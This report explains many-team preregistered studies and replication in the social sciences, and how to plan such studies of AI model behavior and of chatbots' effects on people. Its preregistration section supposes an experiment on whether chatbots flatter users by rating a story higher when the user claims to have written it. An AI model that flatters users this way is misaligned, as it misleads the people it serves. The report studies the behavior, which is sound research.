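# Many-team preregistered studies as a standard for research on AI behavior and its social effects

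## What many-team preregistered studies are and why they are proposed for AI

In a many-team preregistered study, many independent teams test the same claim under a plan they published before collecting data. Psychologists adopted the format in the 2010s, after the field found that researchers who repeated published studies often could not reproduce the findings, a problem known as the replication crisis. Researchers who run experiments on AI models now face similar problems, and some want to adopt psychologists' remedies to prevent a crisis in their own field.

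Publishing a study's plan in advance makes it hard for researchers to adjust the study, knowingly or not, until it gives the answer they hoped for. Other teams are still needed to test whether the answer stays the same with different participants and materials.

### P-hacking, preregistration and Registered Reports

Social scientists usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested effect did not exist. A single test of a nonexistent effect therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a significant result.

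Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot does arithmetic better when the user says "please", and suppose that politeness in fact makes no difference. The researcher tries four polite phrasings on five chatbots, which makes twenty comparisons. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them comes out significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

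P-hacking means trying different choices until a test is statistically significant and reporting only that test. The resulting paper looks the same as one by someone who ran a single test and found something. These choices (which phrasing, which chatbot, which answers to throw out) are called researcher degrees of freedom, and each may be defensible. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, blames the replication crisis largely on such choices and points out that they increase the number of false findings even when nobody intends to cheat.

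Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan of hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting the data. In the example, the researcher would name one phrasing and one chatbot in advance, and the risk of a false positive on that test would return to 5%. Alternatively, the researcher could keep all twenty comparisons and set a stricter threshold for each, such as 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Researchers can still run analyses outside the plan, but these count as exploratory (a search for new hypotheses), while the tests fixed in advance are confirmatory. Medicine adopted preregistration well before psychology did. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and holds over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro, compared with somewhat more than 100,000 public registrations at OSF Registries, which many social scientists use.

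A preregistered study that finds no effect can still go unpublished, because journals prefer positive results. With a Registered Report, the journal peer reviews the study's plan and accepts or rejects it before the results exist, so the results cannot influence the editor's decision. The journal Psychological Science invited such plans in its call for papers on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, with a deadline of 15 October 2026.

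### How often published findings replicate

To reproduce a finding is to run the same analysis on the same data and see whether the same numbers come out. To replicate it is to ask the same question again with new evidence. The lucky comparison in the chatbot example would reproduce every time, since the data file never changes, and would most likely fail to replicate. (Older papers often use "reproducibility" for both.)

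The best-known measurement of reproducibility in psychology is the Reproducibility Project, which 270 authors published as the Open Science Collaboration in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). From November 2011, the coordinators offered volunteer teams articles from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals, releasing a small batch at a time to limit how selectively teams could choose. Each team took one key result to replicate, by default from the article's last experiment. It asked the original authors for their materials, sent them the protocol for comment, registered the protocol publicly and then ran the study. The teams finished 100 replications.

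Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation coefficient *r* (0 for no relationship, 1 for a perfect one), roughly halved, from 0.403 to 0.197. Less strict criteria gave somewhat higher success rates. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, and 68% were significant when the coordinators pooled the original and replication data, a calculation that assumes no bias in the originals. The Open Science Collaboration found little sign that the replications failed because the replicators were less skilled. The strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the teams' experience or expertise did, though this finding is only correlational.

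In April 2026, a program called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) published a test much broader than one covering three journals and one year of psychology. The US defense research agency DARPA funded SCORE to develop automated ways of rating how credible a research claim is, and the replications served as test data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in fields including economics, education and sociology. The researchers made 1,500 of these eligible for replication and matched as many as they could with teams that had the right expertise. The teams completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Before each replication, an independent editor had the design peer reviewed, including by an author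 of the original study if one agreed, and the team preregistered the approved plan. The samples were large enough that a typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

Even so, only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. Counted by claim, the figure was 55.1%. In about a tenth of the papers, the new result was significant but showed an opposing pattern. The median *r* fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The square of *r* is the share of variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in another, so that share fell from roughly 6% to 1%. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers, and chance could easily explain the differences between disciplines.

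Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria for successful replication and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so the figure of "about half" depends a good deal on the criterion. They chose only positive results to replicate, and results that have cleared a threshold tend to be overestimates, so the replications were bound to find somewhat smaller effects. Their choice cannot have mattered much, because in 200 papers where they recorded every outcome, significant or not, 89.6% of 3,066 claims were already significant. Most of the filtering presumably happened before publication, which is the problem Registered Reports target. Tyner and colleagues see the underlying problem as overconfidence in published claims more than the failures to replicate.

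### From many claims to one claim

Both projects used many teams but replicated nearly every finding only once. In SCORE, only three claims had several replications under one shared protocol, and another fifteen had several under different protocols. When a single replication fails, the original result may have been a fluke, the replication may have missed a real effect, or the effect may exist in one setting and not in the other. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as its stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The best choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the original claim, and one replication can try only one option.

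From here on, "many-team study" means a study in which all the teams test the same claim. They may run the same protocol at different sites (many-labs), design their own tests of the hypothesis (many-designs), or analyze the same dataset separately (many-analysts). If their results differ by more than sampling error would explain, the excess is heterogeneity, or real variation in the effect, which is almost impossible to detect with a single study.

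Such projects are often called "crowdsourced". In AI, the word usually refers to paying members of the public to label images or rate answers, but here the crowd consists of researchers. Graham and Smith, in *Crowdsourcing global perspectives in ecology using social media*, define crowdsourcing by its "flexible open call" for volunteers, and in this setting the call goes out to research teams. For example, the organizers of *Project Silicon* are inviting researchers who have planned behavioral experiments in economics or operations management to share their unpublished materials, so that the organizers can compare simulated answers from leading AI models with the answers of real people. Uhlmann, Ebersole and colleagues (2019) had already made the general case for many-team research in *Scientific Utopia III*, arguing that it lets scientists attempt projects beyond the reach of any small group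 and makes the results more reliable. They offered it as a complement to small-team science.

### Two kinds of claim about AI

AI behavioral science studies AI systems by observing what they do, much as psychologists study people without a full account of the brain. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a framework paper by researchers from sixteen institutions, divides the field into three themes: assessing the behavior of AI, using AI as a tool to study people, and understanding how people and AI interact. The first and third themes correspond to the claims this report covers, about how a model behaves and how AI affects people.

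To test a claim about a model's behavior, a researcher writes a prompt, the text given to the model. A script usually sends the prompt through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, so the researcher can ask the same question thousands of times. The researcher also sets the temperature, a number that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. Near zero, the answers barely change from one run to the next, and at higher settings they vary more. The model version is one particular release, identified by its exact name, date or checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's internal values), such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than just "GPT-4".

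Each of these settings is a researcher degree of freedom, and Vaccaro shows how much they can matter. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen beforehand pull a later estimate toward it. The experiment was run under 2,430 specifications, which varied the model family, the standing instructions to the model, the distance of the anchor and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some specifications gave strong anchoring, some none, and some strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could even report that three models from different families all showed the human bias, which would look like a careful robustness check, after picking those three from a much larger set that mostly showed something else. This kind of search is easier with models than with human participants, where the cost of each new run limits it, because another run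 with a model takes seconds and costs pennies.

Claims about how AI affects people are harder to test in bulk. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Hedrih (2026) summarizes the findings in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*: loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may in time make the loneliness worse. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week preregistered randomized trial with 981 people. They varied the mode and type of conversation and found no overall differences between the groups, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The two studies do not strictly contradict each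 other, but together they give no firm answer on whether chatbots make people lonelier. They differ in length and method, and Fang and colleagues compared ways of using a chatbot, so their trial does not show what would have happened without one.

### The proposal and the doubts about it

Vaccaro calls on journals, conferences and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments on AI agents. The proposal examined here would also have many independent teams test each important claim under a preregistered plan, as psychologists now sometimes do. It adds more teams because a researcher who commits in advance to one of 2,430 specifications can no longer choose among them based on the results, but readers still learn the result of only one.

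For claims about model behavior, one team can often run all the variations itself, as Vaccaro did with 2,430. This weakens the case for many teams, but a single team still varies only what it thinks of varying. The case is stronger for claims about people, since few teams can afford large trials in several countries with several AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

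*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial close to the proposed kind of study. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article and look for errors in its code. The success rate for reproduction was 94% for teams working without AI, 91% for teams using ChatGPT as an assistant, and 37% for teams that had to let ChatGPT lead. The teams were subjects in one large trial, whereas in a many-labs study each team would have run its own. Even so, the trial encountered all three of the difficulties that make people doubt the proposal.

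Coordination takes a lot of time and work. Ten organizers ran seven events between February and November 2024, and every participant gave up a working day in return for co-authorship, without pay. The organizers also had to find suitable articles with known errors and train the teams that used AI.

Six versions of ChatGPT were available over those months, so "access to ChatGPT" did not mean quite the same thing at the first event as at the last. This is model churn, in which model versions are replaced, silently updated or withdrawn while research on them is under way. It has no close parallel in the psychology projects. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, treat the rapid evolution of the models as a challenge to rigor across the field. A change of version in the middle of a trial can be mistaken for an effect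 of practice, or can hide one.

Temporal validity is the degree to which a finding made at one time holds at a later time, and adding more teams does not by itself improve it. The study's last event took place in November 2024, sixteen months before the accepted manuscript of March 2026. The gap between the human-only and AI-led teams stayed above 50 percentage points at most events and narrowed slightly at the final one, too little to establish a trend. Brodeur and colleagues say the 37% is probably a lower bound on what a more developed system could do.

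## Choosing what the teams will vary: sites, designs or analyses

The organizers of a many-team study first have to decide what will vary between teams. If every team runs the same protocol on different people, the organizers learn whether the result depends on the people. They learn nothing about the protocol, because a flaw in it would affect every site and the sites could agree on a wrong result. If the teams design their own experiments, the organizers learn whether the result depends on the design, and if the teams separately analyze one dataset, they learn whether it depends on the analysis. In both cases, other sources of error go undetected.

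Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, write this down as a sum. An ordinary standard error covers only sampling error, the luck of which people happened to take part. A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about the hypothesis in general, beyond one group of participants, one experiment and one analysis, faces a total variance of

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2 + \tau_P^2 + \tau_D^2 + \tau_A^2,$$

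where $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance and the other terms are the variance of the true effect between populations (*P*), designs (*D*) and analyses (*A*). The formula assumes that the variances simply add up. Most papers report only $\sigma$. Recruiting more participants shrinks $\sigma$ and does nothing to the other terms. A many-labs study measures $\tau_P$, a many-designs study $\tau_D$ and a many-analysts study $\tau_A$, and in its pure form each holds the other two sources fixed.

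### Many labs: one protocol at many sites

In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues preregistered replications of 28 published psychology findings, using protocols that had been peer reviewed in advance. They collected 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. They ran each protocol in about half of the samples, so each finding got around sixty replication attempts. The Open Science Collaboration had made one attempt per finding. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated, meaning the overall effect was significant and in the original direction.

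Sixty replications can show whether an effect exists only in some places, because the results should then vary more than chance would explain. In *Many Labs 2* they mostly did not. The usual measure of this variation is $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true effect across sites. It is often given in units of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores (0.2 counts as small, 0.8 as large). Only one of the 28 effects had a $\tau$ above 0.20, and eight had a $\tau$ near 0.10. Testing people online rather than in a laboratory made little difference, and neither did changing the order of the tasks. Klein and colleagues concluded that the results depended more on the effect under study than on the sample or setting.

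This is good news for anyone who wants to generalize from one site, but it should be discounted somewhat because nearly half of the findings failed to replicate, and an effect that does not exist can't vary much between sites. In *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, Linden and Hönekopp (2020) found that larger effects also varied more between sites across 57 sets of close replications (a correlation of 0.48).

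The other reason is the choice of sites. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that any conclusion about variation between populations depends on which populations the researchers sampled. Holzmeister's group concedes the point in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al.* (2025), since most multi-lab studies draw on Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, and samples from elsewhere might differ more. But the group disputes the critics' numbers, because they left out one preregistered effect that did not vary at all, and much of the variation in the others disappeared once people who failed attention checks were excluded. Three samples from one recruitment platform also gave very similar results, so some of the apparent difference between populations may come from how platforms screen and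 pay people.

In a study of chatbots, the number of sites matters less than whether they differ in something that could plausibly change the effect, such as how many people already use chatbots or what language they use with them. If the sites are a dozen universities whose students all use the same chatbot in English, the study is closer to having one site than twelve.

### Many designs: one hypothesis, many experiments

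In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (Landy et al., 2020), fifteen teams independently designed studies to answer the same five questions about moral judgments, negotiations and implicit cognition (mental processes that people are not aware of). The organizers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to one version of each study, so that differences in results would reflect the designs rather than the participants. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions, so the conclusion could depend on which team had designed the study.

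A larger project, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), asked more teams to design an experiment on a single question, whether competition affects moral behavior. Ninety-five teams each submitted a design with a competition condition and a control condition. The organizers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 people from the online recruitment platform Prolific to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

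The teams had different ideas of what competition and morality look like. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and in the competition condition they earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. The measure of immorality was how far they overstated their scores. In another, people moved sliders to the midpoint of a scale and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In the competition condition, the best of 25 people at the slider task won £10. A third team handed out symbolic medals for performance and then let people raise or cut the payments of others in their group.

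Across all 45 designs, competition made behavior slightly worse on average (*d* = −0.086). When the organizers applied one standard analysis to every design, seven showed significantly worse behavior under competition at the 5% level, two showed significantly better behavior, and 36 showed no significant difference. The standard deviation of the true effect between designs was 0.169, which is 57% larger than the average standard error of a single design. Huber and colleagues calculated that a team picking one of these designs at random could expect an estimate between −0.48 and 0.31, or between −0.42 and 0.25 with an unlimited number of participants. If the 45 teams had each published a separate preregistered study, some of their findings would have contradicted each other even though no team had made a mistake.

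The spread does not seem to come from a few bad experiments. Each team rated ten other designs before the data came in, and the ratings did not predict the results, although the evidence of heterogeneity was weaker in the better-rated half. The organizers also sorted the designs by how they measured morality and set up the competition, but these categories accounted for only 6.4% of the heterogeneity. The format can show that the choice of experiment matters a great deal, but its main weakness is that the experiments differ in so many ways at once that nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

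A critic could also say that the question was so broad that the 45 teams tested 45 different questions. Huber and colleagues answer that earlier papers had drawn equally broad conclusions from one experiment each. The best known of these papers was about whether markets erode moral values, and its experiment tested whether people trading in a market would let a mouse die for money. I find this answer convincing up to a point, because a researcher who states a broad conclusion should either accept an equally broad test or narrow the conclusion.

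### Many analysts: one dataset, many analyses

Researchers working with existing data still have to decide which cases to keep, how to measure each concept and which statistical model to fit. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of soccer matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Each team used a different model, and 20 found a significant effect while nine did not.

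Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, repeated the exercise with 73 teams and a classic hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries and submitted their analysis plans before running them. All of them were promised co-authorship whatever they found, which took away the usual motive for p-hacking. Of the estimates they reported, a little over half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams' own verdicts split as well: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it. (Some teams gave two verdicts, one for each measure of immigration.)

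The organizers then catalogued the teams' decisions and tested whether 107 of them, along with measures of the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, explained the variation in the numerical results. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing, and there is no reason why immigration should affect all six alike. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but say they aimed to imitate the common situation of a researcher who has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for it. Both points can be true. A many-analysts study partly measures how vague the question is, so organizers who want to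 measure only the effect of statistical choices have to name the exact outcome in advance.

These two projects might be unusually bad cases, since people tend to organize such studies where they expect disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, therefore drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies from SCORE's collection and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the re-analyses within 0.05 of the original Cohen's *d* and 57% within 0.20.

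The true rate of agreement could be higher or lower than the one measured. The analysts had read the original papers, which may have pulled them toward the published answer, and the organizers had dropped studies whose results they could not reproduce. But some analysts may have wanted to find something new. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the original result more often.

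Aczel and colleagues also found that nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every re-analysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning them to conditions. This comparison was exploratory, but it makes sense because random assignment removes many decisions about what to adjust for. Having many analysts is probably less useful for a randomized trial of a chatbot with one clearly defined outcome than for a study of usage logs.

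Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to do little about the spread between defensible analyses, since registering one of them does not make it more correct than the others. A multiverse analysis like Vaccaro's, in which one team runs every combination of choices it considers reasonable, can show the spread and takes fewer resources than recruiting many analysts (or AI agents to stand in for them).

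### Which source is largest

Holzmeister and colleagues put 86 results from many-team projects on a common scale, the heterogeneity factor *H*. *H* is the factor by which the usual standard error grows when it accounts for heterogeneity, so 1 means no heterogeneity and 2 means the margin of error should be twice the reported one. The median *H* was 1.08 for populations, 3.36 for designs and 4.08 for analyses.

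The ranking is uncertain because there were only eleven results on designs, from two papers, and five on analyses, from three, compared with 70 on populations, from 13 papers. One of the five was the soccer study, whose *H* fell from 12.69 to 2.72 when the reviewers removed two outlying teams. *H* also rises with sample size, because it compares heterogeneity with a sampling error that shrinks as studies grow. But the gap between populations and designs also appears in $\tau$, which does not depend on sample size in this way. Among the results in units of Cohen's *d*, the median $\tau$ was 0.06 between populations and 0.23 between designs. Linden and Hönekopp found a similar gap using a different comparison. Average heterogeneity was 0.09 in close replications and 0.33 in 150 ordinary meta-analyses (statistical summaries of published studies), which mix different designs, populations and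 analyses.

Heterogeneity of this size makes a significant result weaker evidence that a hypothesis holds in general. Suppose that 30% of the hypotheses researchers test are true and that each study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. Without heterogeneity, a significant result is correct 88.5% of the time. With an *H* of 2, the chance that the hypothesis holds in general after a significant result drops to 49.2%.

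Psychologists have run many more many-labs studies than many-designs studies, so they have most often measured differences between sites, which appear to be the smallest source of variation in results. Researchers planning many-team studies of AI have little reason to do the same, unless a claim is specifically about differences between countries or groups of users.

### Megastudies and integrative experiments

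In a megastudy, many teams each contribute a treatment, and the organizers test all the treatments at once on the same population, with the same outcome measure and a shared control group. Milkman and colleagues (2021) used the format to compare 54 programs for getting about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. A megastudy resembles a many-designs study, but its teams propose rival treatments to find out which works best, whereas Huber's teams all tried to test the same hypothesis.

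The shared outcome makes the comparison fair, which it would not be if each team had published its own trial with its own measure. But the ranking does not show why the winning treatment did best, because that treatment usually differs from the runner-up in several respects. Its measured effect is also probably an overestimate, since the top result out of 54 is likely to be partly due to luck.

Almaatouq and colleagues, in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, argue that researchers cannot fix this by running more experiments of the usual kind. If two experiments differ in their participants, tasks and measures, nobody can tell why their results differ, and running more such experiments adds little. They propose integrative experiment design instead, in which researchers first list the dimensions along which experiments on a topic could differ, so that every possible experiment is a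 point in a space. The researchers then run experiments at a sample of points across the space, use the results to predict what would happen at untried points, and test those predictions with further experiments.

This addresses the weakness in Huber's project, and Huber and colleagues say that systematically varying design features would be a better way to find out which ones matter. But researchers have to think of the right dimensions, because any they leave out stay fixed and their effects go unseen. The number of combinations is also a problem. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 analyses that differed only in 23 known decisions, and those decisions explained only about 16% of the variation when taken mostly one by one. The rest came from how the decisions combined. An integrative study may therefore need a large number of points before it predicts well, which is practical when each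 point is a batch of prompts but much harder when each is a trial with several hundred people.

### One claim in five designs

For example, teams might test the claim that chatbot use lowers trust between people. Researchers often measure trust by how much money a player sends to a stranger in the trust game, where the experimenter triples that amount and the stranger decides how much to send back.

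In a **many-labs** study, every team uses the same protocol, chatbot and analysis. Teams in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Kenya, for example, would all have people talk to the chatbot every day for four weeks, give a control group a puzzle app instead, and finish with the trust game. If the chatbot group sends less money than the control group in every country, the effect does not depend much on the country. But the cause may not be lower trust. If the chatbot tends to advise people to be careful with money, its users will send less in all four countries, and the agreement between sites will seem to confirm, wrongly, that the chatbot lowers trust.

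In a **many-designs** study, the organizers would recruit people from one pool and randomly assign them to experiments designed by different teams. One team might have people ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with a friend and then measure how much they trust that friend. Another might tell players of the trust game that a chatbot may have written their partner's messages. A third might give people a companion chatbot for a month and count how often they ask a neighbor for help. If trust falls sharply in the second experiment but not in the others, the original claim was too vague, because suspicion of AI-written messages differs from the habit of confiding in a chatbot. The organizers would still not know whether the results hold in another country.

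For a **many-analysts** study, the organizers might take an existing survey that followed several thousand people for two years. Each team would decide what counts as heavy chatbot use, which question measures trust, whether to adjust for loneliness and how to handle people who dropped out. If the teams' answers varied widely, that would show that the published result depended on these choices. Even if the teams agreed that heavy users trust others less, heavy use might not be the cause, because people who already distrust others may be the ones who turn to chatbots, and every team would be using the same data. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes in Fang and colleagues' trial has the same weakness, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use.

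A **megastudy** would compare, say, twenty changes to the chatbot, such as shorter sessions or a suggestion to call a friend, using the trust game to measure the outcome of each. The organizers would learn which change leaves users most trusting. They would also need a group without any chatbot to learn whether chatbot use lowers trust.

An **integrative** study would start from a list of dimensions: minutes of use per day, companion or work assistant, voice or text, whether the other person is a friend or a stranger, and how much users know about that person's use of AI. Three settings for each give 3⁵ = 243 possible experiments. The teams might run 60 of them, predict the results of another 20, and then run those 20 to check the predictions. They could find that trust falls only with long sessions and only toward strangers, a pattern that averaging all the experiments would hide.

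If all five studies used a single model version throughout, none of them would show whether the effect holds for chatbots in general or only for that one chatbot. For claims about AI, the sum at the start of this section therefore needs another term, $\tau_M^2$, for variation between models. Letting each site pick its own chatbot is a poor way to measure this variation, because if the German team uses one model and the Kenyan team another, nobody can separate the effect of the country from the effect of the model. Organizers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to model versions within each site.

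### Matching the design to the claim

Location hardly matters for claims about a model's own behavior. The same prompt sent to the same version with the same settings should get the same range of answers from Nairobi as from Oslo, so a many-labs study of such a claim would mostly test whether the script runs at each site. The teams are more useful if they each write their own prompts and scoring rules.

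| What the claim is about | Example | Suitable design | Sign of a wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a specific result holds for other people | Four weeks with a given chatbot lower the amount people send in the trust game | Many-labs | The sites agree, but the effect disappears when someone changes the task or the measure |
| A broad idea that researchers can test in many ways | Chatbot use lowers trust between people | Many-designs | The teams cannot agree that they tested the same claim |
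| What an existing dataset implies | Heavy chatbot users in a two-year survey came to trust others less | Many-analysts | The analysts agree, and a randomized trial contradicts them |
| Which remedy works best | Of twenty changes to a chatbot, one protects trust best | Megastudy | The winner does no better than the rest with other users, and nobody can say why |
| When an effect occurs | Chatbot use lowers trust only toward strangers | Integrative experiment | Predictions fail for combinations that nobody has run |
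| How a model behaves | A model's estimates move toward a number it saw earlier | Many-designs, with separately written prompts | Most of the spread comes from how the teams score the same answers |

When teams vary the wrong thing and their results agree, nobody has a reason to look further. This is more dangerous than scattered results, which at least prompt people to look for a cause. Organizers can lower the risk by running a small pilot with a few designs, sites and analysts, then having most teams vary whichever of the three changes the results most. Holzmeister and colleagues warn that pilots also let researchers pick the design most likely to give the answer they want, and recommend preregistering a study before the pilot begins.

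Ideally, the organizers would vary sites, designs and analyses together. Each team would propose both an experiment and an analysis, and the organizers would run every proposal on a separate random sample, if possible in several populations. Pooling the results would then give an average and a margin of error that account for all three sources of variation. To tell the sources apart, however, the organizers have to cross them. If forty teams each run their own experiment in their own country, the results will show the total spread but not how much of it comes from the experiments and how much from the countries. Running the same ten experiments in each of ten countries would separate the two, but would require a hundred studies.

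## Writing the preregistration for an experiment on AI models

Once the organizers have decided what the teams will vary, the plan has to fix everything else. Vaccaro catalogs 31 choices open to researchers who run experiments on AI models, from selecting the model to writing up the results. Some are familiar from psychology, such as which statistical test to use. Others arise only because the participant is software, which often has default settings that researchers accept without noticing.

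Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots flatter users by rating a short story more highly when the user claims to have written it. The team shows a model each story in two separate conversations, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and asks for a rating from 1 to 10.

### Choices that experiments on models add

The team has to choose one of dozens of models, most of which come in several versions. It also has to decide how much the model may write while reasoning, whether the model remembers earlier stories and which tools it can use. Vaccaro warns that a model allowed to write more while reasoning may adopt a different strategy.

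The wording of the prompt gives researchers even more freedom. "I wrote this story" and "This is my first story and I'm nervous about it" both identify the user as the author, but the second also hints that the user would like kindness. Psychologists normally finish their materials before they collect data, but researchers who work with models tend to rewrite the prompt as the answers come in. A pilot can therefore become the experiment without anyone deciding it should.

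Temperature affects how much information each extra run adds. At temperatures near zero, counting a hundred answers to one prompt as independent observations will overstate the evidence. At higher temperatures, more of the answers may be unusable.

Some answers will be missing or unclear. If the connection fails, the script can resend the question, and the team has to decide how many times. If the model declines to rate a story, the team can leave the answer out, repeat the question or count the refusal as a result. Leaving it out can create a false effect. A model that refuses to rate a user's weak story, but gives a stranger's weak story a 3, will appear to rate users' stories more highly. The team also needs a parsing rule for turning replies into data. "A solid 7, maybe an 8 with a better ending" could count as 7, 7.5, 8 or no valid answer.

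If the team studies the model's comments instead of its ratings, it will probably have a second model score them for warmth. That model has its own version, prompt and settings, so the team faces most of the same choices again. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices matter when models label texts for social scientists. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, without anyone trying to cheat. A researcher who did want to cheat could have found a significant result in 94.4% of the cases where no effect existed, by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt.

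Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels, used alone, kept the false-positive rate near 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. A team that relies on a judge model should therefore also plan to have people score a sample.

### One experiment, 432 variants

Say the team in the short-story example considers 12 wordings of the prompt, 3 model families with 2 versions each, 3 temperatures and 2 rules for refusals. It can then run its experiment in

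$$12 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 432$$

ways, all of them defensible. If claiming authorship makes no difference to the ratings, each variant still has a 5% chance of a significant result, so the team can expect about 22 of them (0.05 × 432 = 21.6). Around half of these would point in the direction the team had hoped for. The variants share stories and models, so their results are not independent, and the number in any one search could be well above or below 22. The average over many such searches would stay the same.

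Vaccaro quotes Horton, who wrote in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) that an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. The team can apply both refusal rules to the same answers, so it needs only 216 runs to cover all 432 variants. At Horton's rates, these runs would cost $216 and take less than two hours. Running the same 216 experiments with 100 people in each would require 21,600 participants.

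In Vaccaro's view, experiments on AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, often with tools) are dangerous because they are cheap to rerun and leave researchers many choices. Benchmarks, the standardized tests that AI developers use to compare models, are also cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave fewer choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) points out that researchers who use models to stand in for human survey respondents have the same problem as those who study agents.

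Vaccaro's anchoring simulation crossed nine models with three options for the standing instruction (a request to behave like a person, an offer of an incentive, or no instruction), three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the estimate moves toward the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero (the estimate moved away from the anchor) to above 1.

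The simulation probably overstates the problem somewhat, because each specification used a single estimation question. Most researchers would average over several, which would narrow the range. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro's template for preregistering such experiments asks for the information below. The right-hand column shows what the short-story team might write.

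| Part of the plan | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, with the API version and access dates; for a downloadable model, the fingerprint of the file and any compression | gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17 through OpenAI's API, January 2027 |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, random seeds, limits on length, time and retries | Temperature 1.0; at most 2,000 tokens (word pieces); one retry after a failed connection |
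| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including standing instructions and examples | Both versions of the prompt and all 40 stories |
| Pilot history | How many wordings and models the team tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Nine wordings on two models; the team kept the one with the second-largest effect |
| Confirmatory test | The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Average difference in rating across the 40 stories; paired t-test at the 5% level |
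| Unusable answers | What counts as a refusal or an invalid answer, and what happens to it | No number from 1 to 10: ask once more, then exclude; report refusals for each condition |
| Judge model | Its version and prompt, and what to do if it refuses or if judges disagree | A named model scores the comments; two people score 100 of them as a check |
| Sharing | Where the raw answers, data and code will go | All prompts and replies on a public archive |
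| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun | Signed by every member of the team |

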